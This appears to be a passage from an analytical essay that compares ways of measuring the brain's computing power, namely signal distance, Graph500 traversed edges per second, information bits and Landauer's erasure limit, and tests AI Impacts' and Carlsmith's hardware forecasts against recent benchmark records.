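A deeper problem with Merkle's unit is that a higher score can mean a worse design. If engineers halve a machine's length in every direction and change nothing else, it does the same work at the same rate, but its signals travel half as far, so its score is halved. If they then use the energy saved to run it faster, the score may only return to its original value, even though the machine now does twice as much work per second.

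Gianinazzi and colleagues look for programs with the lowest total distance for this reason. The brain also has ways of reducing this distance. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* proposes that neurons that do more processing in their dendrites need to send fewer signals to other neurons, and that artificial networks could save energy in the same way. A brain that worked like this would score lower on this measure than one that solved the same problem with simpler neurons and more spikes.

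Measuring signal distance can greatly overstate a chip's performance relative to the brain's. In the cortex, a spike travels about 1/175 of a millimetre for each synapse operation. Suppose a chip imitates that operation by fetching a 16-bit weight from memory 15 millimetres away. Even without counting the request for the weight, the chip's signal distance is 240 bit-millimetres, 42,000 times the spike's. A chip that matches one cortex in synapse operations per second would therefore be rated as equal to 42,000 cortices.

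The unit also does not account for a signal's content or what happens when it arrives. The Ethernet cable does no computing and only delivers the bits it receives, but it carries 10¹⁰ bits per second each way over 100,000 millimetres, a total of 2 × 10¹⁵ bit-millimetres per second. This equals Merkle's upper bound for the whole human brain and is over 100 times the highest estimate above of the distance that the brain's spikes actually cover.

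## Counting traversed edges per second

The Graph500 benchmark measures how fast a computer follows the connections in a graph, regardless of how far signals travel. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by links, called edges. People and their friendships form a graph, and so do neurons and their synapses. The benchmark's unit is traversed edges per second (TEPS).

Bader, Berry and colleagues (2010) designed the test in *Graph 500 Benchmarks 1 (“Search”) and 2 (“Shortest Path”)* for programs that search large collections of connected data. They argued that computers built for three-dimensional physics simulations were poorly suited to this work, and that nobody could improve them without a meaningful benchmark. Graph 500, the group that runs the ranking, published its first list in 2010 as a complement to TOP500. AI Impacts quotes John Gustafson, then a director at Intel Labs,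 who thought that vendors had made 64-bit arithmetic so fast that its speed hardly predicted performance across the range of applications.

### How a computer earns its score

A run goes through these steps:

1. A program generates a list of random edges. The testers choose a number called the scale, and the graph has 2 to the power of that number of vertices and 16 times as many edges. At scale 26, that is 67 million vertices and 1.07 billion edges.
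2. The computer arranges the list in whatever form suits its search.
3. It runs 64 separate searches, each from a different random vertex. A breadth-first search visits all the neighbours of the starting vertex, then all of their neighbours, and so on. For each vertex, it records which other vertex led there.
4. A second program checks the results.
5. The testers divide the number of edges by the time each search took, and average the 64 rates.

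TEPS = edges in the part of the graph connected to the starting vertex ÷ duration of the search

In June 2025, for example, Fugaku searched a graph of 140.7 trillion edges in an average of 0.69 seconds, which gives 204 trillion TEPS.

The random graph is designed so that a few vertices have a huge number of edges and most have only a few. The generator uses a square table with a row and a column for every vertex, and each cell stands for a possible edge. To place an edge, it picks one quarter of the table, with probabilities of 57%, 19%, 19% and 5%, then picks a quarter of that quarter in the same way, and so on until it reaches a single cell. It then shuffles the vertex numbers, so a vertex's neighbours can be anywhere in memory. The search needs hardly any arithmetic and spends most of its time fetching data from unpredictable places.

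The rules forbid running several searches at once, so a computer can't raise its score by sharing each memory fetch among many requests, as AI companies do to get closer to a chip's peak FLOPS. This makes TEPS a better guide than FLOPS to the speed of one simulated brain.

However, the score leaves out the time needed to arrange the graph. Graph 500 lists 6,788 seconds (almost two hours) of construction time for Fugaku's run, in which each search took less than a second. The graph must then stay the same for all 64 searches, whereas a brain changes its synapses as it learns.

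### Credit for edges that the search skips

A search needs to reach each vertex only once, but there are 16 edges per vertex, so most edges lead to vertices the search has already found. Fast programs avoid following many of these edges by changing direction partway through. At first, they follow edges outwards from the vertices they have just found. Once few vertices remain unfound, they check the edges of each remaining vertex instead, stopping when one leads to a vertex the search has just reached. This can reduce the number of edges examined by up to a factor of ten.

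The program still gets credit for every edge in the connected part of the graph. If a connected graph has 1,000 vertices and 16,000 edges, and a search takes a millisecond, the score is 16 million TEPS whether the program examined all the edges or only 2,000. This rule is sensible for a benchmark of search speed, because it avoids penalising a program for finding a quicker way to the same answer.

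Counting edges that the program skipped is a poor rule for comparing a computer with a brain. A neuron adds up the spikes that reach it, so a simulation that skipped all but the first would get the wrong result. A search needs, in principle, just one edge per vertex, so a TEPS score could be up to 16 times the number of edges the program followed.

Teams also tune their entries in other ways. Fixstars' *Supercomputer “Fugaku” Achieves World No. 1 in Graph500* (2025) describes software that removes vertices that don't affect the result. The team also searched for random seeds (the starting numbers that determine a run's random choices) that gave good performance. This is a milder version of how computer makers picked favourable tests for their MIPS ratings in the 1980s.

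### The case for measuring a brain in TEPS

AI Impacts proposed in May 2015 that TEPS could also measure brains. A brain cannot run the benchmark, but its TEPS can be estimated by treating neurons as vertices and synapses as edges, so that each synapse operation traverses an edge. The group's estimate of 18 to 640 trillion synapse operations per second therefore becomes 18 to 640 trillion TEPS.

The main reason for choosing this unit is that communication may be the brain's bottleneck. AI Impacts points out that large computers often use more resources to move data than to process it, and that this gets worse with size because the number of connections grows faster than the number of processors. The brain is a large computer in this sense, and it devotes a lot of energy and tissue to its axons. It would probably have evolved to use those resources for something else if communication were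 not valuable. AI Impacts accepts that a computer of similar ability might not have the same bottleneck, since a different design may have different limits.

One practical reason to use TEPS is that spikes are easier to count than "operations", because nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its computations. AI Impacts also expected, but had not investigated, that custom chips would speed up communication much less than arithmetic. If so, a new chip design would be less likely to make a forecast in TEPS wrong. The energy-efficiency rankings give this expectation some support. In Graph 500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), an experimental machine called JiFeng, built from chips with reconfigurable circuits, scores 12.5 billion TEPS per watt, while a server with ordinary Intel processors scores 22.3 billion on a graph 64 times as large.

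AI Impacts called its estimate a "relatively independent complement" to estimates based on computation. This holds for the computer's side, which is measured with a graph search instead of an arithmetic test. But the brain's side uses the same two inputs as most of the computation estimates, so an error in either input affects both kinds of estimate.

### Is a traversed edge like a synapse operation?

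The comparison assumes that a computer does about as much work to traverse an edge as a brain does to deliver a spike to a synapse. A spike may carry more information than an edge traversal, because its exact timing can matter. One contributor to the AI Impacts estimate expected this to make a difference of less than a factor of two, since doubling the number of moments at which a neuron could fire adds only one bit of information.

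A bigger difference is that synapses have strengths. Bader and colleagues allow breadth-first searches to leave out edge weights, because the search doesn't need them and they would take up memory. A brain simulation needs a weight for every synapse that a spike reaches, so traversing an edge takes less work than even the simplest synapse operation.

AI Impacts also leaves out communication inside neurons, such as signals between branches of a dendrite. It argues that nearly all long-distance communication is between neurons, and that this alone is enough to create a bottleneck. That seems right for bandwidth between processors, because a simulation can usually keep all the compartments of one neuron on one processor. But the omission makes the brain's TEPS figure at best a lower bound on what a simulation needs, as AI Impacts also suggests.

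That bound can be very loose. Fugaku's Graph500 score of 2 × 10¹⁴ TEPS is about 250,000 times the 8 × 10⁸ synapse operations per second estimated earlier for its mouse-cortex simulation, which used slightly fewer nodes. Most of the difference comes from the simulation's detailed neuron models, whose computation TEPS doesn't measure.

### Does the shape of the graph matter?

A vertex in the benchmark has 32 edges on average, since the graph has 16 edges per vertex and each edge has two ends. An average neuron has 3,600 to 6,400 synapses, counting both incoming and outgoing connections in the same way. AI Impacts argues that this difference matters less than the total number of edges and how often the computer traverses them. For example, ten connected vertices with ten edges each have almost as many outward links as one vertex with ninety, and the two should be about equally difficult for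 a computer to process.

The brain's wiring may even be easier for a computer to traverse than the benchmark's graph. The benchmark scatters neighbours at random, which should be an especially hard case, while the brain's connections are probably more local. The LineShine simulation is consistent with this: each process sent spikes to only about 6% of the others on average.

Size is more of a problem. AI Impacts expected the total effort to grow in proportion to the number of edges times its logarithm, because a computer needs longer numbers to identify the vertices of a larger graph. Under this rule, each edge in a graph with 180 trillion edges would take only 1.6 times as long as each edge in a graph with a billion. Actual results can be much worse:

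| Machine | Smaller graph | Larger graph | Slowdown | Slowdown expected from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM POWER8+ with Tesla P100 | 204 billion TEPS at scale 26 | 41.7 billion TEPS at scale 30 | 4.9 times | 1.13 times |
| Tianhe Exa-node prototype | 1,166 billion TEPS at scale 27 | 1,055 billion TEPS at scale 30 | 1.10 times | 1.10 times |

The rule works for the Tianhe prototype, though its two runs used different software. It fails for the IBM machine, probably because the larger graph no longer fits in the graphics processor's memory. The effort per edge rises slowly while the graph fits in one kind of memory, then jumps when some of it has to go into a slower kind. A brain-sized graph has to be split across hundreds or thousands of computers, and a logarithm doesn't capture the jump in effort that causes.

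### The records

When AI Impacts made its estimate, the record was 23.8 trillion TEPS, held by Sequoia, an IBM supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. This was just above the bottom of the estimated range for the brain, so AI Impacts concluded that if communication was the bottleneck, existing hardware could probably match a brain, or at least a thirtieth of one.

Later records announced by Graph 500 (2021), Graph 500 (2023), Fixstars and NVIDIA are higher. The last column is the score divided by the number of edges, which is how many times per second the machine gets credit for traversing each edge.

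| List | Machine | Trillion TEPS | Trillion edges | Times per edge per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Sequoia | 23.8 | 35 | 0.7 |
| June 2021 | Fugaku | 103 | 35 | 2.9 |
| June 2023 | Fugaku | 137 | 70 | 1.9 |
| June 2025 | Fugaku | 204 | 141 | 1.5 |
| November 2025 | 8,192 H100 processors | 410 | 35 | 12 |
| For comparison | Human brain | 18 to 640 | 180 to 320 | 0.1 to 2 |

The November 2025 record is 23 times the low estimate for the brain and about two-thirds of the high one. If the search followed only one edge in 16, the machine traversed about 26 trillion edges per second, which is above the low estimate but only 4% of the high one. Graph 500 set a June 1, 2026 deadline for entries to the next list, so there may already be a higher score.

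The record graph has one-ninth to one-fifth as many edges as the brain has synapses. Fugaku's 2025 graph has almost 80% as many edges as the low estimate of the brain's synapses, and Fugaku went through it 1.5 times per second, within the range of average firing rates. In graph size and traversal rate, Fugaku's second-place run resembles a brain more than the record run does. The H100 machine was faster because it went through a smaller graph more often, which would not help to simulate a brain at normal speed.

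Much of the progress came from software. Fugaku's score doubled between 2021 and 2025, although the computer was the same. In June 2025, Graph 500 listed a 512-node H100 system in the same Dallas data centre at 127 trillion TEPS. Five months later, NVIDIA scored 3.2 times as much with about twice as many nodes. Its new software let the graphics processors send small messages directly to one another, without going through general-purpose processors. A TEPS record therefore depends on the best available program as well as the machine, and a forecaster who treats it as a property of the hardware will mistake better programming for faster computers.

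The search in the TEPS test finds a route to every vertex but makes no use of what the vertices stand for. NVIDIA therefore goes well beyond what the test involves when it describes TEPS as a measure of how fast a system can "think" and associate pieces of information.

### Testing the price forecast

AI Impacts priced a billion TEPS at $0.26 per hour in 2015. For comparison, Sequoia cost roughly $250 million, or about $9,500 per hour over three years, which works out at $0.40 per billion TEPS per hour. The starting price is therefore reasonable. It gives:

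18,000 billion TEPS × $0.26 ≈ $4,700 per hour

640,000 billion TEPS × $0.26 ≈ $170,000 per hour

AI Impacts guessed that the price falls tenfold every four years, while stressing that this rate was fairly uncertain. To reach $100 per hour, the low figure has to fall 47-fold and the high figure 1,700-fold. That takes about 7 and 13 years respectively, which puts the expected dates in 2022 and 2028. (The summary of the estimate says 7 to 14 years.)

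By November 2025, ten and a half years later, the price should have fallen about 420-fold, to $0.0006 per billion TEPS per hour. At that price, the record of 410 trillion TEPS, set on 8,192 H100 processors, would cost about $250 per hour, or 3 cents per processor. Customers actually pay dollars per hour for each H100. At an assumed $2, the machine costs $16,384 per hour, or $0.04 per billion TEPS. That is only a 6.5-fold fall since 2015, or tenfold every 13 years.

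Rent includes electricity and the owner's profit, while Sequoia's price covers only the purchase, so the comparison is slightly biased against the H100. But these added costs can't explain a gap of more than 60-fold. Other large machines probably do worse, since NVIDIA claims its run delivered three times the performance per dollar of a comparable top-ten entry with about 9,000 nodes. The forecast looks far too optimistic for big graphs.

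The forecast looks much better for small machines. Tianhe-HNU, a single server at Hunan University with 64 processor cores, scores 1,845 billion TEPS and draws 83 watts. If such a server costs $50,000 and lasts three years, it costs $1.90 per hour, or $0.001 per hour for each billion TEPS. That is within a factor of two of the forecast.

| Basis of the price | Edges in the graph | Per billion TEPS per hour | Brain, low estimate | Brain, high estimate |
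|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2015 | not specified | $0.26 | $4,700 | $170,000 |
| Forecast for November 2025 | not specified | $0.0006 | $11 | $390 |
| H100 record, at an assumed $2 per processor | 35 trillion | $0.04 | $720 | $26,000 |
| Tianhe-HNU, at an assumed $50,000 | 1.07 billion | $0.001 | $19 | $660 |

At the price implied by the Tianhe-HNU run, a computer can match the low estimate for the brain for well under $100 an hour. The H100 record puts the price at seven times that $100 threshold. Different assumptions about rent or server prices would shift these figures, but the prices used here would have to be badly wrong to close the roughly 40-fold gap between the two runs.

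Tianhe-HNU gets its score by searching a tiny graph extremely fast. The graph has 1.07 billion edges, and the score counts each one about 1,700 times per second, while a synapse in the brain receives at most about two spikes per second on average. This works out to 29 billion edges per second for each core, although an ordinary core runs at only a few billion clock cycles per second. The program must be skipping most of the edges or handling many in a single step.

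Ten of these servers would match the low estimate in TEPS, but they couldn't hold the brain's graph. The benchmark's raw list uses 16 bytes per edge, so 180 trillion edges need 2.9 petabytes. Tianhe-HNU has about 3 terabytes of memory, so storing the list would take about 950 such servers, at $1,800 per hour. Those servers would also have to exchange messages constantly, which a single server avoids.

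Power consumption gives some idea of how much this matters. TSUBAME4.0, a Japanese supercomputer, searched a graph of 34 billion edges on 128 nodes at 5.4 trillion TEPS. According to Graph 500, it drew 394 kilowatts, which works out to 13.6 million TEPS per watt, and Tianhe-HNU's figure is 1,640 times as high. Matching the low estimate for the brain would take about 800 watts at Tianhe-HNU's efficiency and 1.3 megawatts at TSUBAME4.0's. The machines differ in many ways, so graph size and the use of many nodes can't account for the whole gap. Still, a price or power figure per TEPS means little unless it was measured on a graph big enough for the job.

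### Testing the conversion to FLOPS

AI Impacts also used TEPS to estimate the brain's FLOPS. Among a small number of computers with scores for both, TEPS seemed to rise in proportion to FLOPS, at about 1.7 billion TEPS per teraflop (10¹² FLOPS). If brains have the same ratio:

brain's FLOPS = brain's TEPS ÷ (TEPS per FLOPS in computers)

This gave about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS. (With the rounded ratio, the upper end is 3.8 × 10¹⁷.) The method is attractive because it doesn't require deciding how many floating-point operations one synapse operation equals. It relies instead on the assumption that brains and computers divide their resources between communication and computation in similar proportions.

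The ratio is unstable across newer machines. The table combines the June 2025 Graph500 scores with the HPL results listed alongside the HPCG ranking.

| Machine | Trillion TEPS | HPL, petaflops | Billion TEPS per teraflop | Implied FLOPS of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' sample | various | various | 1.7 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ to 3.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Fugaku | 204 | 442 | 0.46 | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ to 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
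| Aurora | 69 | 1,012 | 0.069 | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ to 9.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Frontier | 30 | 1,353 | 0.022 | 8.2 × 10¹⁷ to 2.9 × 10¹⁹ |

The ratios for the three supercomputers differ by a factor of 21. Frontier is the fastest of the three at arithmetic and the slowest at graph search, and Fugaku is the reverse. The two tests may have used different numbers of nodes on the same machine, but that could explain only a small part of the spread. Frontier and Aurora get most of their FLOPS from graphics processors, which greatly increase arithmetic speed without a matching increase in how fast data moves between nodes. Three machines are too few to establish a trend, but they show that TEPS and FLOPS don't reliably rise together.

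All three ratios are lower than AI Impacts' 1.7. A lower ratio gives a higher FLOPS estimate for the brain, so switching from the older sample to Frontier makes the brain appear 78 times as powerful. This change reflects the supercomputer's design, not anything about the brain. Software also affects the estimate. Better programs doubled Fugaku's TEPS between 2021 and 2025, which would halve a FLOPS estimate for the brain based on Fugaku.

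Small graphs lower the estimate instead. If Tianhe-HNU's 64 cores together sustain about 2 teraflops, a rough guess for processors of that type, it manages about 900 billion TEPS per teraflop. That ratio puts the brain between 2 × 10¹³ and 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOPS. The same count of spikes and synapses can therefore put the brain below the 10¹⁵ FLOPS that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough, or more than 10,000 times above it, depending on the machine used for the conversion.

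Carlsmith calls this approach the communication method. He discusses it only briefly and doesn't base an estimate on it, but he thinks it deserves more research. A better version would probably drop the single ratio and compare how much information a brain and a machine can each move over various distances. It would also need a reason to expect the brain to have the same balance between communication and computation as a computer. Engineers can buy more arithmetic units without buying a faster network, and modern chip prices encourage this. Brains evolved under a quite different tradeoff, in which both computation and communication use energy and space.

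## Counting bits and bit erasures per second

Converting the brain's TEPS into FLOPS gives a different answer for each machine used in the conversion. Bits avoid this problem, because the definition of a bit doesn't refer to a machine at all. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, so naming one of 1,000 possible objects takes about 10. Some options are usually more likely than others, and Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of information covers this with a general formula, in which p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the options:

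bits per choice = −(p₁ × log₂ p₁ + p₂ × log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin gives 1 bit of information per toss. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time gives only 0.08 bits, because its result is easy to guess.

The formula works equally well for keystrokes, spikes and network traffic. But its user must still choose where in the brain to count, and published figures range from 10 to about 5 × 10¹⁶ bits per second.

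### Bits carried by spikes

The mathematician John von Neumann made an early estimate in *The Computer and the Brain* (1958). He took a nerve cell to register about 14 distinct impressions per second, counted each as one bit, and assumed 10¹⁰ cells:

10¹⁰ neurons × 14 bits per second = 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits per second

Neuroscientists now count about ten times as many neurons as von Neumann did, and they can measure how much information a spike carries. They present the same stimulus many times, treat the variation in the neuron's response as noise, and calculate how much the rest of the response reveals about the stimulus. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives about 2 bits per spike as typical across many species. If 10¹¹ neurons average one spike per second, the total is 2 × 10¹¹ bits per second, close to von Neumann's figure.

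Christiano suggested a figure of about 10 bits per spike to Carlsmith. A neuron that fires once per second, with timing precise to a millisecond, could fire at any of 1,000 moments, and log₂ 1,000 is about 10. This is the spike's capacity if the receiving neuron makes use of every millisecond difference in timing, whereas the experiments measure how much information is actually used.

*Non-destructive whole-brain monitoring using nanorobots* (Martins and colleagues, 2012) estimated how much data a fleet of hypothetical microscopic robots would have to transmit to record all the brain's electrical signals. The total was 5.5 × 10¹⁶ bits per second, about 400,000 times von Neumann's figure. The paper estimated that spikes arrive at synapses 4.3 × 10¹⁵ times per second, which works out to about 13 bits for each arrival.

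Most of the difference comes from counting a spike again at every synapse it reaches. If a spike carries 2 bits and reaches 7,000 synapses, counting at the synapses gives 14,000 bits, but 6,999 of the 7,000 copies add no new information. The synapse count is therefore far too high as a measure of information, but it is a better guide to how much work the brain does, since each synapse applies its own strength to its copy.

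### Ten bits per second of behaviour

Zheng and Meister also count bits in what people do, by asking how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time and ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. A skilled typist produces 120 words per minute, or about 10 characters per second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random letters. Counting the keys on the keyboard, which gives about 5 bits per character, would therefore overstate the rate fivefold.

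To check that slow fingers aren't the limit, they look at tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a recent record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds:

65 bits ÷ 5.5 seconds ≈ 12 bits per second

A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Estimates for other tasks range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects.

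The table shows how much the figure for a person depends on where one counts.

| Where the bits are counted | Calculation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Cones (colour-sensitive cells) of one eye | 6 million cells × 270 bits | 1.6 × 10⁹ |
| Optic nerve, strongly stimulated | 1 million axons × 50 spikes × 2 bits | 10⁸ |
| All neurons, von Neumann | 10¹⁰ neurons × 14 bits | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| All synapses, Martins and colleagues | 4.3 × 10¹⁵ spikes × 13 bits | 5.5 × 10¹⁶ |
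| A typist's keystrokes | 10 characters × 1 bit | 10 |

Zheng and Meister call the ratio of the information the senses take in to the information behaviour uses the "sifting number". They put it at about 10⁸ and consider it unexplained. By their figures, a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, the same rate as the whole person.

Even for a single activity, the number of bits per second depends on the level of description. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites a rate of about 39 bits per second for speech sounds and an estimate of about 13 bits per second for the words in the same speech.

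### Replies to the ten-bit figure

Anthony Zador, whom Zheng and Meister thank in their paper, told Scientific American that the paper seems to identify a fundamental limit on conscious thought. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that including unconscious activities such as walking could give much higher rates, according to a news item from his employer, Case Western Reserve University (2025).

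Matt Angle, who runs the brain-implant company Paradromics, estimates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that describing a person's posture alone takes about 465 bits per second. His company would benefit commercially if the brain had more than 10 bits per second to transmit, but his point about movement is reasonable. Replacing 10 with 465 would still leave the senses taking in about two million times as much as behaviour uses, so it would do little to resolve the puzzle that interests Zheng and Meister. The higher figure matters more for comparing brains with machines, because a robot that has to stay upright needs to control far more than a typing program does.

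*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains why the two figures can both be right. The lower one measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove per second. Pressing a key slightly harder doesn't change the text, so it adds nothing to this figure, although the brain still has to control the finger.

Zheng and Meister also respond to the objection that unconscious learning must absorb a great deal of detail. They cite an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges within about a 40-degree range of angles instead of the usual 180, and their visual cortex partly reorganised to match. Even if it had adapted perfectly, it would have learned only log₂(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits. This calculation is a good measure of how much information the kittens kept, but it leaves out all the processing their brains did on weeks of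 images to extract those 2 bits.

### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

Physics sets a limit on another kind of bit count. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit has a minimum energy cost, however clever the machine. Before the erasure, a memory cell could be in either of two states, and afterwards it is in one particular state whatever it held before. The cell has become more orderly, and the second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total disorder to fall, so the surroundings must become more disordered by at least as much. The machine achieves this by releasing heat:

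minimum energy per bit erased = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 kelvins:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

A brain that used all of its 20 watts to erase bits at this price could erase:

20 ÷ (2.97 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second

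*Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) gets the same total and calculates what it allows per neuron and per synapse. Each neuron could erase about 78 billion bits per second, and a brain that stored one bit at each synapse could rewrite all of those bits 7 million to 70 million times per second. That is millions of times more often than spikes arrive, so we can learn very little from the bound about what the brain does.

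Sandberg did the same calculation in 2016 and got 1.6 × 10²² operations per second. He used 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure, which is too low by a factor of 2.3. He probably used the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural one, which would produce exactly this error.

The factor of 2.3 affects one of his conclusions, although a factor that small rarely matters in this subject. He divided the total among 8,000 synapses for each of 100 billion neurons, which gave each synapse 20 million operations per second. Simulating a synapse as a Hodgkin–Huxley compartment takes 1.2 million FLOPS, so he concluded that synapses are within a factor of about 17 of the physical limit. With the correct energy, the factor is 7. A computer with the brain's power and temperature could then run the simulation only if each floating-point operation erased no more than 7 bits.

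Sandberg also estimated how many bits the brain actually loses. He used a result from Monteforte and Wolf, who found that small uncertainties about the state of a simulated network grow by about 1 bit per spike. At that rate, 10¹¹ neurons firing once per second would lose about 10¹¹ bits per second, which requires at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts. If he is right, each spike amounts to about one irreversible yes-or-no decision, and the brain uses about 67 billion times the minimum energy. That gap is much wider than the factor of 10⁸ that Levy and Calvert found for a neuron's computation.

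### Carlsmith's limit on the brain's FLOPS

Carlsmith uses the erasure bound to set an upper limit on the FLOPS needed to match the brain, and calls this the limit method. The calculation would be easy if the brain did ordinary floating-point arithmetic. An operation on two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit number, so it erases at least 8 bits unless the machine saves one of the inputs. Real circuits erase more because they also discard intermediate results.

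| Erasures per operation | Most operations per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 10²¹ |
| 8 (8-bit operation, ignoring intermediate steps) | 9 × 10²⁰ |
| 512 (8-bit multiplication with an efficient current design) | 10¹⁹ |

But the brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic. Carlsmith extends his example of the bridge to explain the difficulty. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of the old bridge used no more than 100,000 pounds. If the bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to build another. If it is steel, the amount of mortar doesn't settle how many bricks would do the same job. To get from erasures to FLOPS, he needs two further claims:

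1. A minimal useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, on average.
2. One floating-point operation is enough to capture what matters about it, on average.

The first claim could be wrong because computing doesn't always require erasing. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, loses information, since an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. A NOT gate, which swaps 0 and 1, loses none. In principle, a machine can do any calculation using only reversible steps, which erase no information. Christiano pointed out that if evolution had access to useful reversible steps, brains might have relied on them from the start.

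Two physicists whom Carlsmith consulted, Jess Riedel and Jared Kaplan, expected the brain to erase a lot of information anyway. In Riedel's example, a rock flies at someone's head, and the brain has to reduce the trillions of photons reaching the eye to a decision to dodge left or right, discarding nearly all the other information. A neuron also resets its voltage after a spike, which erases any useful information the voltage carried.

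Carlsmith finds arguments based on the brain's energy use more convincing. One molecule of ATP releases about 25 kT, enough for 36 bit erasures at the minimum energy Landauer's principle allows. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least 10 ATP molecules to do as much computing as one floating-point operation. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ molecules per second, so its limit would be 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS. Carlsmith notes that such arguments hardly depend on Landauer's principle, because they compare the brain's energy use directly with the computing it does, without counting bit erasures.

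The second claim has a large margin for error. By Meier's round figures, a synapse uses about 10⁻¹⁴ joules each time it transmits a signal, enough energy for over 3 million erasures. The limit therefore allows over 3 million floating-point operations per transmission, compared with the 100 in Carlsmith's high estimate.

That margin also makes the limit less useful, because it rules out few estimates. Using a seven-layer network for every neuron would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOPS, which is below the highest ceiling in the table but above the other two. The limit does exclude the range of 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOPS that Sandberg once used "just to be on the safe side". Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOPS, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. He bases this largely on the confidence of the experts he spoke to, and doesn't consider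 the method airtight.

### Wolpert's doubts

David Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation at the Santa Fe Institute, was one of those experts. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) records that he accepted the calculation as a rough first pass. He thought that it might get into a popular science journal but not a physics journal, and that a rigorous version would take a large research project.

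Landauer's original formula applies to a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, in contact with surroundings at a single temperature. In the modern version, the minimum energy depends on the drop in entropy, which Shannon's formula measures. Erasing a memory cell that is 99% likely to hold 0 can therefore take as little as 8% of the usual minimum. Wolpert mentioned correlations between distant bits as another complication. If two cells always hold the same value, they contain one bit between them, and the minimum energy for erasing both is the same as for erasing one bit. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by kT ln 2 therefore limits how much information it can erase per second, but it could clear more memory cells than that.

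The brain also takes in new information constantly while it does many computations at once, so its total entropy stays roughly steady. Landauer's principle applies to the drop in entropy at each step, and nobody knows how to divide the brain's activity into steps. Wolpert said the bound does hold for a simplified brain that takes one input, finishes one computation and then starts the next.

He expected the result to be a large overestimate because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon. He had helped show that the cell's protein-building machinery comes within about a factor of 100 of the limit, but he doubted that neurons come anywhere near that.

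Wolpert also rejected the idea that reversible steps could get around the limit. A machine that stores enough information to run backwards has to erase it before starting a new problem, and he thought this cancels out the energy saved. Riedel and Christiano disagreed and thought the overheads of reversible computing were manageable. If Wolpert is right, Carlsmith's first claim is more likely to be true. But Wolpert also raised a problem for the second claim, because the brain's chemistry may do directly what a silicon chip can only simulate with a lot of extra computation.

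### How little a bit count reveals about work

"Bits per second" can refer to the bits a neuron transmits, the bits it erases or the bits that change what a person does. These rates aren't comparable, even though they share a unit. A spike can carry 2 bits to a neuron that doesn't respond to them, and a brain can erase billions of bits in choosing a single keystroke.

Counting erasures has the same defect as measuring signal distance, because a worse design can score higher. A V100 graphics processor has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times per second. If every transistor switched at every tick and each switch erased a bit, the chip would erase 2 × 10¹⁹ bits per second, or 200,000 for each floating-point operation. A redesign that did the same arithmetic with half the switching would halve the chip's score. The ratio of the chip's figure to the brain's is not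 meaningful either. The V100 equals 1/335 of a brain if we use the most erasures the brain's power supply allows, and 200 million brains if we use Sandberg's estimate of what the brain actually erases.

Some hard problems require no erasures. Carlsmith's example is splitting a number into the two primes that were multiplied to make it. Each such number has only one pair of prime factors, so the answer contains the same information as the question, and a machine could in principle compute the answer without erasing anything. For a large number, the machine would still need to do an enormous amount of arithmetic.

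Counting the bits in the output doesn't measure computation either. A language model that produces text at speaking speed, 150 words per minute, outputs 12.5 bits per second at 1 bit per character. Mistral Large 4 needs about 3.3 × 10¹¹ FLOPS to do this, or 26 billion floating-point operations per bit. A loudspeaker playing a recording of the same words delivers them at the same rate with almost no computation.

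## What each unit does to a forecast

Most people who count the brain's operations want to turn the count into a date. The classic way to do this is to pick a figure for the brain, plot how much computing power a fixed sum of money has bought in past years, and extend the line until it reaches the brain's figure. If the amount doubles at a steady rate, then:

years until the crossing = log₂(brain's figure ÷ amount the money buys now) × doubling time

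Suppose the brain is estimated to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, $1,000 buys a computer that performs 10¹², and the speed that $1,000 buys doubles every two years. A $1,000 computer must become a thousand times faster to match the brain, which takes about ten doublings, or about 20 years.

This gives a date only for the hardware, which is useless without the right software. Carlsmith notes that Moravec and Kurzweil both recognised this and offered further arguments. Moravec told the economist Robin Hanson that he thought computer power was the pacing factor for AI at the time. Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to software.

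### Moravec's dates

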